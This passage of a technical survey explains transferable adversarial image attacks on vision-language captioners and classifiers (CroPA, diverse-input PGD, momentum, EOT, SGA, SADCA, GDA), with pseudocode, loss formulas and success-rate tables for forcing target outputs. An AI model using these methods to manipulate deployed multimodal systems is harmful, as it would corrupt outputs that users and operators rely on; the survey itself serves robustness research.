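The simplest remedy is to optimise the image for several prompts at once. Luo and colleagues go further with their Cross-Prompt Attack, or CroPA, which also changes the prompt during the attack. If τ is a change to the vectors that represent the prompt's words, the attack solves

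min over δ, max over τ:  L(x + δ, prompt + τ; target)

PGD steps on the image make the target text more likely, and less frequent steps on the prompt vectors make it less likely. The image therefore has to work even with prompts optimized against it. The attacker then discards the prompt vectors, and the victim model receives an ordinary prompt.

Mittal, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting CroPA*, repeated the experiments with the original code. The table gives the share of captioning prompts to which OpenFlamingo replied with exactly the target text, at a budget of 16/255. The first figure in each cell comes from Luo and colleagues and the second from the reproduction:

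| Target text | One prompt | Ten prompts | CroPA with ten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "unknown" | 5% / 14% | 31% / 29% | 34% / 42% |
| "I am sorry" | 34% / 25% | 60% / 61% | 72% / 69% |
| "metaphor" | 14% / 10% | 42% / 49% | 62% / 58% |
| "not sure" | 0% / 0% | 2% / 0.3% | 17% / 0.1% |

An image optimised for a single prompt usually fails on others. Schlarmann and Hein made the same captioner output a four-word sentence every time at only 4/255, but they kept the prompt fixed. The test prompts vary widely, from requests for a description to "What would be the perfect title for this image?". Optimising for ten prompts helps a great deal, and CroPA usually adds a little more. The reproduction confirms this except for "not sure", where CroPA's advantage disappeared.

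Captioning was also the hardest task for most of these targets. In the original study, CroPA with the target "unknown" succeeded on 74% of all prompts, which included questions and requests for a one-word label, but on only 34% of the captioning prompts. This may be because a short fixed answer is less natural when the prompt calls for a sentence. When Mittal and colleagues placed two example images before the altered one, captioning success fell from 42% to 3%, whereas in the original study it had fallen only from 34% to 26%.

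### When a shared encoder is not enough

An adversarial image that works across prompts may still fail on other models. Luo and colleagues report targeted success rates near zero between captioners with very different architectures. The rate was about 10% between BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, which is built on BLIP-2 but has a different language model.

Mittal and colleagues tested untargeted transfer instead. They also tried an added feature loss, which pulls the value vectors inside the encoder (the information its attention layers pass between patches) towards those of a picture that matches the target text. These are their success rates on captioning prompts:

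| Surrogate → victim | Ten prompts | CroPA | CroPA with the feature loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 → InstructBLIP | 24.8% | 61.5% | 88.8% |
| BLIP-2 → LLaVA | 6.3% | 36.7% | 84.3% |
| BLIP-2 → OpenFlamingo | 8.9% | 18.2% | 38.8% |
| OpenFlamingo → LLaVA | 1.7% | 4.3% | 11.7% |
| OpenFlamingo → BLIP-2 | 1.2% | 3.8% | 11.8% |

It is unclear what counts as a success in these rates. Under one of the study's two definitions, an attack succeeds if the output differs at all from the clean one. A rate of 1.2% would then mean that almost 99% of captions stayed the same word for word at 16/255, which is hard to believe. Mittal and colleagues probably used a stricter test, closer to their other definition, which requires the victim model to give a wrong answer.

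They explain the pattern by shared encoders, which fits the first row but not the fourth, where transfer between OpenFlamingo and LLaVA was among the weakest even though both build on CLIP's ViT-L/14. Wang and colleagues' encoder attack spoiled captions on both models with the same images. CroPA's loss runs through the surrogate's language model, so its images can overfit to a decoder that the victim doesn't have. In every row, adding a loss on the encoder's internal features at least doubled the success rate or raised it by more than 20 percentage points. An attacker who knows that the victim uses a public encoder therefore has good reason to leave the decoder out of the loss.

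## How does the diverse-input variant work?

DI-PGD computes many of its gradients on a randomly resized and padded copy of the image instead of the original. The rest of PGD stays the same, and a step still takes one forward and one backward pass. Xie and colleagues designed the method to reduce overfitting to the surrogate. They tested it only on classifiers, so their success rates measure how often the attack produced wrong class labels, not wrong captions.

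### A defence turned into an attack

The transformation began as a way to protect classifiers. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) added two random steps before a network, which slightly enlarged each image and placed it at a random position in a frame of zeros. Without these steps, the Carlini-Wagner attack reduced the accuracy of Inception-v3 from 100% to zero. When the same altered images went through the steps first, accuracy was 96.9%. The steps helped less against the single-step FGSM, raising accuracy from 33.0% to 52.4% at a budget of 10/255.

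Resizing an image by at most about a tenth could undo hundreds of optimisation steps. A perturbation that fails on its own surrogate after such a small change is unlikely to work on a different network. The researchers therefore put the transformation inside the attack, so that the perturbation has to work on many versions of the image. They compare this to data augmentation, in which developers resize, crop or rotate training images to keep a network from overfitting.

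### One changed line

Let T be the random transformation, with a new size and position at each use. Then define T(x; p) as T(x) with probability p and as the unchanged image x otherwise. The untargeted attack is

x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign(∇ₓL(T(x(t); p), y)) )

As pseudocode:

```
x_adv = x   (or a random image within the budget)
repeat N times:
    with probability p:  u = T(x_adv), with a new random size and position
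    otherwise:           u = x_adv
    g = gradient of L(u, y) with respect to x_adv
    x_adv = x_adv + α · sign(g)
    clip x_adv to within ε of x and to the valid pixel range
return x_adv
```

The attack uses the copy u only to compute the gradient, then discards it. It applies the step and the projection to the untransformed image, so the finished image keeps its original size, has no border and stays within the budget. With p = 0, the attack is plain PGD.

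Xie and colleagues call their method DI²-FGSM, for Diverse Inputs Iterative Fast Gradient Sign Method, where the exponent stands for the two words that begin with I. It adds the transformation to I-FGSM, while DI-PGD adds it to PGD with its random start. In Torchattacks, a software library of attacks on classifiers, the two differ only in the `random_start` option, which is off by default. Other papers use the names DIM, DI-FGSM or DI. Readers can't tell from these names whether the attack also uses momentum, which is described below. *The Scissors Effect* (Jiang and Chen, 2026) tests DI-FGSM with momentum, but Torchattacks leaves momentum out by default.

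### Using a caption loss or a feature loss

An attack on a captioner replaces the class loss with the caption loss on the transformed copy, L(T(x), y), where y is a correct caption or, in a targeted attack, the target caption. Teacher forcing works as before because the transformation changes only the image. Resizing and padding also keep a correct caption correct, whereas mirroring can make it wrong by reversing text in the image or moving an object from left to right. Xie and colleagues also tried rotating and flipping in their tests on classifiers, but resizing with padding gave the best transfer.

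The transformation makes a targeted attack harder because each token of the target caption has to be the model's most likely next token on many views of the image. *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* reports that PGD failed to control LLaVA's output precisely for random pairs of prompts and images, even without the transformation. Malik and colleagues succeeded on LLaVA, but they used 10,000 iterations. An attacker who adds random views will therefore probably need many iterations.

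For a feature loss, the attacker also has to choose what to compare the transformed image with. With diverse inputs, a loss that pushes the features away from those of the clean image, such as the one in *Learning Transferable Perturbations for Image Captioning*, naturally becomes

maximise ‖f(T(x + δ)) − f(T(x))‖²

with the same random size and position in both terms. If the second term were f(x), the transformation alone would create some distance, and the attack would get credit for it. The problem is worse for losses that compare patch tokens one by one, because shifting the image puts different content into each patch. Using T(x) takes one extra forward pass through the encoder per step. A targeted attack can instead keep the target picture's features fixed, since every view of the altered image should resemble that picture.

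### How many views are there?

In the original setting, the image measures 299 by 299 pixels. T picks a whole number r from 299 to 329, enlarges the image to r by r pixels and places it in a frame of 330 by 330. This leaves 330 − r rows to divide between the top and the bottom. If every whole-pixel position is possible, there are 331 − r vertical positions and as many horizontal ones, so the total number of views is

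Σ (331 − r)² for r = 299 to 329, or 2² + 3² + … + 32² = 11,439

The earlier defence used a 331-pixel frame and one more size, which gives 12,528 views. The code released with the attack, *attack.py*, allows slightly fewer views than the formula. Its random offset never takes the highest possible value, so at least one row of padding remains at the bottom and one column at the right. That leaves 1² + 2² + … + 31² = 10,416 views.

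These views are not equally likely, because T samples the size first and then the position. Each size has a 1 in 31 chance of being chosen, but the largest has only 4 possible positions and the smallest has 1,024. A given view at the largest size is therefore 256 times as likely as a given view at the smallest. With 18 steps and p = 0.5, an attack uses only about nine transformed views.

Some details of the code matter for anyone who adapts it to captioners:

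- The padding is grey, not black, because the code rescales pixel values to run from −1 to 1 before it adds zeros. In software that uses values from 0 to 1, the same zeros give a black border.
- All images in a batch (ten by default) share the same random size and position at each step.
- The attack takes the network's own first prediction as the label to move away from, so the attacker doesn't need to know the correct one. On a captioner, the surrogate's caption for the clean image could serve the same purpose.

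### How the gradient gets back to the original pixels

The loss depends on the transformed copy, but the attack has to change the original image. Once T has picked a size and position, each pixel of the copy is either a weighted sum of original pixels or a constant in the border. The transformation therefore has the form T(x) = Ax + b, where A is a matrix and b holds the border values, which are all zero here. If u = T(x), the chain rule gives

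∇ₓL(T(x)) = Aᵀ · ∇ᵤL(u)

Multiplying the gradient by Aᵀ, the transpose of A, sends each value back to the original pixel it corresponds to. This discards the values in the border and adds together the values for pixels of the copy that come from the same original pixel.

Take a single row of three pixels a, b and c. Suppose that T enlarges it to four pixels by copying the nearest original pixel, as the released code does, and then adds a zero at each end:

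| Transformed row | 0 | a | a | b | c | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (invented) | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.7 |

The values 0.5 and 0.7 belong to the border and are discarded. Pixel a receives 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, b receives 0.4 and c receives −0.1. An untargeted step therefore raises b and lowers the other two. Attack software computes these pixel values automatically during backpropagation.

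Shrinking an image by the same copying method leaves some pixels without a gradient. If four pixels become three, one of them isn't copied, so its gradient is exactly zero and the step doesn't change it. In a whole image, this happens to entire rows and columns. Zou, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Resized-Diverse-Inputs, Diversity-Ensemble and Region Fitting*, show these stripes and attribute them to diverse inputs in general. Enlarging alone can't produce the stripes, because every original pixel has at least one copy, so they probably come from the step in the researchers' own method that shrinks the image back. Other resizing methods blend neighbouring pixels, which leaves fewer of them without a gradient. The affected pixels also change from step to step as the size and position change.

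### A version for captioners with a fixed input size

Inception-v3 normally takes 299-pixel images, but it can process a 330-pixel image because it averages its final features over all positions. Many captioning models are less flexible. For example, a CLIP ViT-L/14 encoder for 224-pixel images requires exactly 16 by 16 patches and has a learned position vector for each.

The simplest solution is to shrink the image and pad it back to its original size. Torchattacks controls this with a resize rate, set to 0.9 by default. A 224-pixel image can then shrink to about 202 pixels, which leaves 22 rows and 22 columns of padding and 23 × 23 = 529 possible positions at that size. In the original setting, a 299-pixel image in a 330-pixel frame also takes up about 90% of the width, but resizing makes objects up to 10% larger in pixels instead of smaller.

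Zou and colleagues enlarge and pad the image as in the original method, then resize the whole frame to the image's original size. They add this resizing because a larger input shifts the network's output, even if the network accepts larger images, so the original method can't go far beyond 330 pixels. Resizing lets them use a much wider range of sizes, and they transform the image at every step of the attack (p = 1). An attacker who applies the original transformation before a captioner's own resizing is using much the same method.

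The choice of version can change the results. Jiang and Chen found that, on surrogate classifiers trained to resist attacks, diverse inputs reduced transfer by 9.1 percentage points with a shrinking version (resize rate 0.9) and by 14.2 with an enlarging one (1.1). A paper that reports only "DI with p = 0.5" therefore leaves out a detail needed to repeat the experiment.

### Adding momentum

Xie and colleagues also combined diverse inputs with momentum, which makes each step depend on earlier gradients as well as the current one:

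g(t+1) = μ · g(t) + ∇ₓL(T(x(t); p), y) / ‖∇ₓL(T(x(t); p), y)‖₁

x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign(g(t+1)) )

The norm ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values. Dividing by it gives each step's gradient the same weight, regardless of its size. The decay factor μ sets how much of the earlier sum to keep. Setting μ = 0 removes momentum, while Xie and colleagues used μ = 1, which keeps earlier gradients at full weight. The momentum in APGD reuses the previous change to the image instead of past gradients.

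The attack with momentum alone is called MI-FGSM, and the attack with both momentum and diverse inputs is called M-DI²-FGSM. The transformation T produces a new view of the image at each step where it is applied, so the running sum in M-DI²-FGSM combines gradients from many views.

### The ImageNet experiment

Xie and colleagues tested their attacks on 5,000 ImageNet photographs that all seven of their classifiers labelled correctly. They used a budget of 15/255, a step size of 1/255 and p = 0.5. Their formula for the number of steps gives 18 at this budget, after rounding down. These are the success rates with Inception-v3 as the surrogate:

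| Attack | Inception-v3 (white-box) | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | ResNet-152 | Inception-ResNet-v2 trained to resist attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 64.6% | 23.5% | 21.7% | 21.7% | 3.6% |
| I-FGSM | 99.9% | 14.8% | 11.6% | 8.9% | 1.5% |
| DI²-FGSM | 99.9% | 35.5% | 27.8% | 21.4% | 2.8% |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 36.6% | 34.5% | 27.5% | 4.7% |
| M-DI²-FGSM | 99.9% | 63.9% | 59.4% | 47.9% | 7.0% |

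Diverse inputs more than doubled the success rate of I-FGSM on each of the three normally trained victims and did not reduce it on the surrogate. Momentum alone helped at least as much. On all three victims, combining the two added more than the sum of their separate gains. On Inception-v4, for example, diverse inputs added 20.7 percentage points to I-FGSM, momentum added 21.8, and the combination added 49.1.

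Xie and colleagues write that DI²-FGSM transfers much better than FGSM to normally trained networks. That is true for most pairs of source and target networks, but the two attacks succeeded almost equally often from Inception-v3 to ResNet-152. Even the best attack in the table rarely succeeded on the network trained to resist attacks.

The attack's success also depended on the surrogate. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, M-DI²-FGSM fooled the three normally trained Inception networks 74.8–78.9% of the time, and its success rate on the resistant Inception-ResNet-v2 rose to 19.0%.

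Diverse inputs also improved the Carlini-Wagner attack, which doesn't use sign steps. In a test on 1,000 photographs, they raised the success rate against Inception-v3 from 11.4% to 33.0% for adversarial images made using ResNet-152. Like Show-and-Fool, this attack penalises distortion instead of capping it, so one could add the transformation to Show-and-Fool in the same way.

### Attacking several surrogates at once

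An image that fools several networks is more likely to fool another one. To attack K classifiers together, Xie and colleagues average their logits:

l(x) = w₁l₁(x) + … + w_K l_K(x), with weights that add up to 1

The attacker then averages the captioners' logits and computes a single loss from the average. This works only if the captioners share a vocabulary and split text into the same tokens. Otherwise the logits at a given position correspond to different pieces of text, and the attacker has to add up the caption losses or feature losses instead.

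In the ensemble tests, the researchers attacked six of their seven networks and used the seventh as the victim. The table shows two of these tests, one with each kind of victim:

| Attack | Six surrogates | Victim: Inception-v4 | Six surrogates | Victim: resistant Inception-ResNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 96.9% | 36.4% | 94.3% | 8.8% |
| DI²-FGSM | 89.6% | 67.9% | 93.2% | 30.4% |
| MI-FGSM | 96.9% | 65.9% | 94.6% | 15.8% |
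| M-DI²-FGSM | 91.1% | 80.6% | 94.9% | 39.4% |

Transfer improved greatly, especially to the resistant network, where diverse inputs now helped more than momentum. Part of the improvement on that network probably comes from the choice of surrogates, since two of the six had also been trained to resist attacks. In the first test, diverse inputs reduced success on the surrogates by about 6 to 7 points. Fooling six networks on many views within 18 steps is harder than fooling one.

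Xie and colleagues also tested the attacks on entries from a 2017 competition at the machine-learning conference NIPS. With an ensemble of eight surrogates, M-DI²-FGSM succeeded 73.0% of the time on average, against 66.4% for MI-FGSM, the method that had won the competition. Three of the six victims were also among the surrogates, so these averages understate the gain in transfer. On the other three, the competition's best defences, M-DI²-FGSM averaged 51.4% and MI-FGSM 35.7%. The gain was largest on the defence that used random resizing and padding (from 45.7% to 69.8%), as expected, because the attack applies the same transformation. It was smallest on the winning defence, which used a network to remove noise from the image (from 14.9% to 20.0%).

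### Choosing p, the number of steps and the step size

Xie and colleagues varied each setting using ensembles of six classifiers. As p rose from 0 to 1, success on the unseen network rose and success on the surrogates fell. A small p gave most of the improvement in transfer and reduced success on the surrogates only a little. At p = 1, the attack never computes a gradient on the untransformed image, which is the version the victim will receive.

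"Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity" recommends p = 1 when the target model is unlike any known network, and a moderate value when it might be one of the surrogates. The Competition entry used p = 0.4. An attacker with access to the captioner doesn't need the attack to transfer, so p = 0 is the obvious choice unless the image also has to survive resizing.

Increasing the number of steps from 15 to 31 made DI²-FGSM more effective against both the surrogates and the unseen networks. For M-DI²-FGSM, the extra steps did not further improve transfer to the networks trained to resist attacks. The advantage of momentum also shrank as the number of steps grew. Captioning attacks usually run for longer, so these trends may not continue over hundreds or thousands of steps.

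Smaller steps raised white-box success for both attacks. They also improved the transfer of M-DI²-FGSM but hardly affected that of DI²-FGSM. The researchers set the number of steps to ε/α so that every run could reach the edge of the budget. A smaller step size therefore always came with more steps, so the test can't separate the two effects.

The effect of p is similar on newer classifiers, except on the small images of CIFAR-10. Jiang and Chen used an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate and four ImageNet classifiers as victims, three of them much more recent than the 2018 networks. Transfer rose steadily with p, from 43.9% at p = 0 to 58.8% at p = 1. On CIFAR-10, the gain peaked at 3.9 points at p = 0.4 and had almost disappeared by p = 1.

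In the same study, the gain from diverse inputs depended heavily on the implementation. With the Torchattacks library, diverse inputs raised transfer from ResNet-50 to a classifier called Swin-B from 40.9% to 54.1%. With a second library, they raised it only from 23.9% to 24.1%. Jiang and Chen note that the libraries differ in their default number of steps, step size and preprocessing. The gain from DI-PGD on one set-up therefore does not reliably predict the gain on another.

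### Averaging many views at each step

DI-PGD resembles an older method, expectation over transformation (EOT). *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced EOT to make images and objects that fool a classifier from many angles and under different lighting. In one test, the classifier labeled a 3D-printed turtle "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs.

EOT optimises the average loss over a chosen set of random transformations. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it by drawing m transformations and averaging the results. Inside PGD, the two methods use these directions:

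- DI-PGD: sign( ∇ₓL(T(x; p), y) ), with a single draw
- EOT: sign( (1/m) · Σⱼ ∇ₓL(Tⱼ(x), y) ), with m draws

For 3D objects, Athalye and colleagues averaged over 40 views per step, at least 8 of them new each time. With 40 views, a 500-step run takes 20,000 forward and backward passes instead of 500, which is a lot of computation when each pass goes through a large language model.

Averaging can also change the direction of a step. Suppose a pixel's gradient is 0.1 on three of four equally likely views and −0.6 on the fourth. The average is −0.075, so an untargeted EOT attack that uses all four views lowers the pixel. DI-PGD with p = 1 draws one view at a time and discards the size of the gradient, so it raises the pixel in three steps out of four on average. Over many steps, DI-PGD without momentum tends to move a pixel according to the most common sign of its gradient, while EOT uses the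 sign of the average gradient. M-DI²-FGSM lies between the two because it adds up gradients before taking the sign, although those gradients come from successive versions of the image.

Jiang and Chen built a predictor of whether diverse inputs would help a given surrogate. It used averages over 20 views, but the attacks they applied it to drew one view per step. The predictor was right for only 2 of 7 new surrogates, and they think the mismatch in the number of views may be part of the reason.

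The methods also differ in purpose. EOT usually assumes that the attacker has the victim's weights and wants the image to stay adversarial after transformations, whereas DI-PGD uses transformations to help the image fool a different network. EOT is therefore the natural attack on a model that transforms its input. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used it against the random resizing and padding defence and reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero with a perturbation budget of about 8/255.

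Software tools use the name expectation over transformation (EOT) for different methods. The EOT tool in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) averages a classifier's gradients over a set number of random transformations. The EOTPGD attack in Torchattacks also averages several gradients, two by default, but has no setting for a transformation. It suits models that are themselves random. On a captioner with no randomness of its own, it would average identical gradients and give the same result as plain PGD, with twice the gradient computations by default.

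## Do input transformations improve transfer between captioners?

Input transformations probably help images crafted on one captioner fool another, but the gain measured on captions is small. In a direct comparison, an attack without a transformation lowered an unseen captioner's CIDEr score by 26.5 points, and adding random resizing and padding lowered it by another 3.1. Such direct tests are scarce. Researchers have more often tested transformations on image-text retrieval, where the gains are often much larger. The strongest transfer attacks on captions tend to change the loss and the number of steps along with the transformation, so it is hard to tell what each contributes.

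### Diverse inputs on an unseen captioner

The direct comparison comes from *Learning Transferable Perturbations for Image Captioning*. The surrogate was Show, Attend and Tell, trained on a small set of photographs called Flickr8k. The victim had a different design and had learned from COCO. No attack could change a pixel value by more than 16 levels. These are the scores of the victim's captions, with CIDEr multiplied by 100 to match the usual scale:

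| Attack | CIDEr | BLEU-4 | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 117.2 | 0.349 | – |
| Random noise | 115.5 | 0.344 | 28.50 |
| I-FGSM | 94.2 | 0.288 | 27.83 |
| MI-FGSM (with momentum) | 90.7 | 0.277 | 27.80 |
| MI-FGSM with diverse inputs | 87.6 | 0.272 | 27.37 |
| FGSM (one step) | 87.8 | 0.272 | 26.53 |
| Show-and-Fool | 88.7 | 0.276 | 25.82 |
| The researchers' own generator | 73.5 | 0.238 | 26.43 |

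The experiment compares MI-FGSM with M-DI²-FGSM, which both use momentum, rather than plain PGD with DI-PGD. The paper gives neither the number of steps nor the transformation probability. The two attacks took 3.5 and 3.6 seconds per image, so they probably ran for the same number of steps.

Diverse inputs added about as much as momentum had (3.1 points against 3.5). All nine caption metrics moved in the same direction, but they score the same captions, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. In ImageNet classification, adding diverse inputs to momentum had raised success on one unseen classifier by 27 percentage points. The two measures aren't comparable, but the captioning result doesn't suggest an effect that large.

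Part of the 3.1 points may come from a larger perturbation. Both attacks had the same limit, but the diverse-input attack used slightly more of it. PSNR, which measures how close the altered image is to the original (higher is closer), dropped from 27.80 to 27.37. That corresponds to a perturbation about 5% larger, or roughly half a pixel level. Small differences in size can matter. When the researchers raised the limit for their own attack from 12 to 16 levels, another captioner's CIDEr score fell from 79.2 to 53.5, or about 6 points per level.

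Single-step FGSM transferred as well as the diverse-input attack and took only 0.1 seconds per image, though it distorted the images more. The researchers attribute the iterative attacks' poor transfer to overfitting. If they are right, diverse inputs only restored the transferability that the extra steps had reduced.

The best attack in the table doesn't use random transformations. It trains a network on 6,000 photographs to produce a perturbation in a single pass, using a feature loss, a caption loss and a loss that separates the image from its caption in a shared feature space. It lowered CIDEr by 14.1 points more than the diverse-input attack, with perturbations about 11% larger. On five unseen captioners, it reduced CIDEr by 33% to 43%. The resulting scores of 66 to 78 are still far above the score of about 3 that unrelated human captions get, so many of the captions must still have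 described the picture.

### Dropping patches at random

In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on newer captioners. They tested PNA, an attack designed for vision transformers, with and without PatchOut, which ignores randomly selected image patches when computing each gradient. Like diverse inputs, PatchOut varies which part of the image determines each step, though it doesn't resize anything.

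The surrogate was CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder, the budget was 8/255 and each attack ran for 100 steps. The captioners had to describe Flickr30k photographs in one sentence. A vision-language model then judged whether the sentence was a reasonable description of the clean photograph, and a "no" counted as a success for the attack. The table also gives the CLIP similarity between caption and clean photograph, multiplied by 100, where a lower value means a stronger attack:

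| Captioner | Success, PNA | Success, with PatchOut | Similarity, PNA | Similarity, with PatchOut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo | 53.4% | 70.9% | 27.9 | 30.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 22.6% | 17.6% | 31.4 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 22.6% | 19.0% | 32.3 | 32.6 |
| BLIP-2 | 21.9% | 17.6% | 31.0 | 31.0 |
| Kimi-VL | 17.4% | 20.6% | 31.1 | 31.2 |
| GPT-4o | 6.4% | 3.8% | 33.1 | 33.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.2% | 5.4% | 33.4 | 33.4 |

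According to the judge, PatchOut made the attack weaker on four captioners and stronger on three. The large gain on OpenFlamingo is doubtful, because the captions also became more similar to the photographs. Zhang and colleagues think that dropping patches spreads the perturbation too thinly over the parts of the image that matter. Random variation during the attack didn't reliably improve transfer here.

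### Several scales at once

DI-PGD draws one random view per step. The Set-level Guidance Attack (SGA) instead uses five copies of the image at every step, at 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.25 and 1.5 times its size, with some random noise added. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Set-level Guidance Attack*, designed it for retrieval models, so its loss compares images with texts. With f as the image encoder and g as the text encoder, the attack on the image solves

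minimise over δ:  Σₛ Σₘ cos( f(resize(x + δ, s)), g(t′ₘ) )

where s runs over the five scales and t′ₘ over about five captions of the image. The attack also replaces one word in each caption, because in retrieval it alters both image and text.

Lu and colleagues use several captions to address a weakness in earlier attacks. In around half of the failed transfers they examined, the altered image had moved away from the one caption used in the attack but was still close to another correct caption on the victim model. Untargeted attacks on captioners have the same problem when they use a single reference caption.

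Altered images crafted on ALBEF also lowered BLIP's caption scores. The images were crafted with the retrieval loss, a budget of 2/255 and ten steps. BLIP's CIDEr score was 133.3 on clean COCO images. It fell to 125.5 under Co-Attack, an older method that uses one caption and one scale, and to 116.0 under SGA. SGA more than doubled the drop, but most of the caption quality remained at this small budget.

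This result doesn't show how much the scales contributed, because SGA also adds captions to the loss. Lu and colleagues tested the two separately only for retrieval, with ALBEF as the surrogate and CLIP as the victim. Transfer improved as they added scales. It was best with scales from 0.5 to 1.5 and lower with a wider range. Using more than one caption also helped, though the benefit soon levelled off.

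They also added diverse inputs, the resize-and-pad version, to two older attacks. The table shows how often the correct text no longer ranked first for an image:

| Attack crafted on ALBEF | ALBEF itself | TCL | CLIP with a ViT | CLIP with a CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text changes only | 11.6% | 12.6% | 29.3% | 32.7% |
| PGD plus text changes | 65.7% | 17.6% | 31.2% | 32.8% |
| The same with diverse inputs | 56.4% | 16.8% | 24.2% | 25.5% |
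| Co-Attack | 77.2% | 15.2% | 23.6% | 25.1% |
| Co-Attack with diverse inputs | 47.0% | 22.2% | 25.6% | 27.0% |
| SGA | 97.2% | 45.4% | 33.4% | 34.9% |

Diverse inputs improved Co-Attack's transfer by 7 points on TCL and by about 2 on the CLIP models, but reduced its success on the surrogate by 30 points. Ten steps may be too few for the attack to work across many random views of an image, even on the surrogate.

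Adding diverse inputs to PGD seems to have reduced transfer to CLIP by about 7 points, to below the rate for text changes alone. This is hard to explain if only the image attack changed, because PGD and the text attack work independently here. The text changes probably differed between the two runs, so the result is poor evidence that diverse inputs reduce transfer. Lu and colleagues conclude that attacks on image-text models need more than methods borrowed from attacks on classifiers, and the SGA results support this better than the PGD comparison does.

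### Crops, blocks and mixtures

A padded copy still contains the whole picture, but a crop leaves out part of it. *Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) bases its attack, SADCA, on crops. At each step, SADCA makes ten copies of the image. It crops each one to a random region covering 40% to 80% of the area, enlarges that region to full size and applies a random change such as a rotation, a flip or a different brightness. A crop can remove an object that the caption mentions, so the caption may no longer fit every copy.

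SADCA's loss is contrastive, meaning that it pushes the image away from its own captions and pulls it towards the captions of 20 randomly chosen other images. The attack also keeps updating the altered texts and joins pairs of them into longer ones. Li and colleagues ran the same captioning test as Lu and colleagues, from ALBEF to BLIP on COCO, but at 8/255. DRA and SA-AET are two methods published after SGA:

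| Attack | CIDEr | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 133.3 | 39.7 |
| SGA | 91.4 | 28.0 |
| DRA | 88.3 | 27.2 |
| SA-AET | 65.7 | 21.0 |
| SADCA | 50.3 | 17.4 |

SADCA lowered CIDEr by 83 points, twice as much as SGA, but it also used far more computation. It processes 500 views per image (50 steps with ten views each), while SGA processes 50 (ten steps with five views each). On another dataset, SADCA took 4.4 hours and SGA took 50 minutes. Li and colleagues built versions of SGA and SA-AET with 50 steps and a stronger transformation, but didn't include them in the captioning test.

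On retrieval, their results separate the transformation from the number of steps. They added SIA, which divides an image into blocks and transforms each block differently. The table shows success at finding the wrong text on ALBEF, with a CLIP model as the surrogate:

| Attack | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| SGA | 22.4% | 21.2% |
| SGA with SIA | 44.9% | 54.3% |
| SA-AET | 36.6% | 45.6% |
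| SA-AET with SIA | 54.5% | 79.0% |

SIA doubled SGA's success at ten steps. Another 40 steps added 9 points with SIA but made SGA slightly worse without it. SIA seems to have kept the extra steps from overfitting the image to the surrogate. SA-AET gained from extra steps even without SIA, but gained much more with it. At 50 steps, SIA added between 5 and 40 points to SGA's transfer, depending on the pair of models, and the gains were smallest when the surrogate was a CLIP model with a CNN encoder.

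Li and colleagues then kept SADCA's loss and swapped the transformation. These are average success rates on three unseen retrieval models per surrogate, again for finding the right text. BSR shuffles and rotates blocks of the image:

| Surrogate | Resize and pad | SIA | BSR | SADCA's crops and mixed texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | 80.9% | 81.1% | 84.9% | 88.4% |
| TCL | 84.5% | 83.7% | 88.8% | 88.1% |
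| CLIP with a ViT | 59.6% | 84.7% | 85.5% | 90.7% |
| CLIP with a CNN | 36.7% | 55.6% | 50.2% | 60.7% |

Resize-and-pad did much worse than the other transformations with a CLIP surrogate, but all four were fairly close with ALBEF or TCL. Replacing DI-PGD's transformation may therefore help more when the attack uses CLIP encoders, as most attacks on captioners do. However, the last column doesn't isolate the effect of cropping, because that version also mixes texts.

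The transformations rank similarly in a test of universal perturbations, where one pattern has to work on every image. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* describes HRA, an attack that mixes images, and compares its mixing method with other transformations, using CLIP as the surrogate and retrieval as the task. On average over six unseen models, the correct text lost first place for 60.7% of images with HRA's own mixing method and 59.2% with a simpler one, MixUp, compared with about 56% for block-wise changes or shifts and 53.8% for rescaled copies. All these rates include the effect of altered texts, which alone reached 35.6%. No version perturbed the image without a transformation, so the comparison shows which transformations worked better but not how much any of them added.

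HRA had a modest effect on captions. With a budget of 12/255, its pattern lowered BLIP's CIDEr score from 131.4 to 106.6 when the surrogate was CLIP and to 108.2 when it was ALBEF. The best earlier universal attack in the comparison lowered the score to 114.8 and 109.3, respectively.

### How much comes from the loss?

Zhang and colleagues' main attack, the Grounding-Driven Attack (GDA), uses PGD with no random transformation in its standard form. It therefore shows how far an attacker can improve transfer to captioners through the loss alone. The researchers added its parts one at a time, with the same surrogate, judge and prompt as in their PatchOut comparison:

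| Version of the attack | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push features away from those of the clean image | 39.0% | 25.0% | 23.5% |
| Also push the image away from its caption | 44.2% | 30.0% | 28.7% |
| Also disrupt the patches linked to each noun | 48.8% | 31.2% | 35.4% |
| Also spend more of the budget on those regions | 55.4% | 39.0% | 41.2% |

The attack finds the regions by getting a short caption of the clean image from another model, then using CLIP gradients to estimate how much each patch contributes to the match with that caption. Zhang and colleagues chose these regions because different models attend to different parts of an image. Hiding the regions that match the caption also damaged new captions more than hiding random patches did.

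The two additions to the loss raised success by 6 to 12 percentage points. The last row adds another 6 to 8 points, but it breaks the usual perturbation budget. GDA keeps the average limit at 8/255 and lets the limit vary between pixels:

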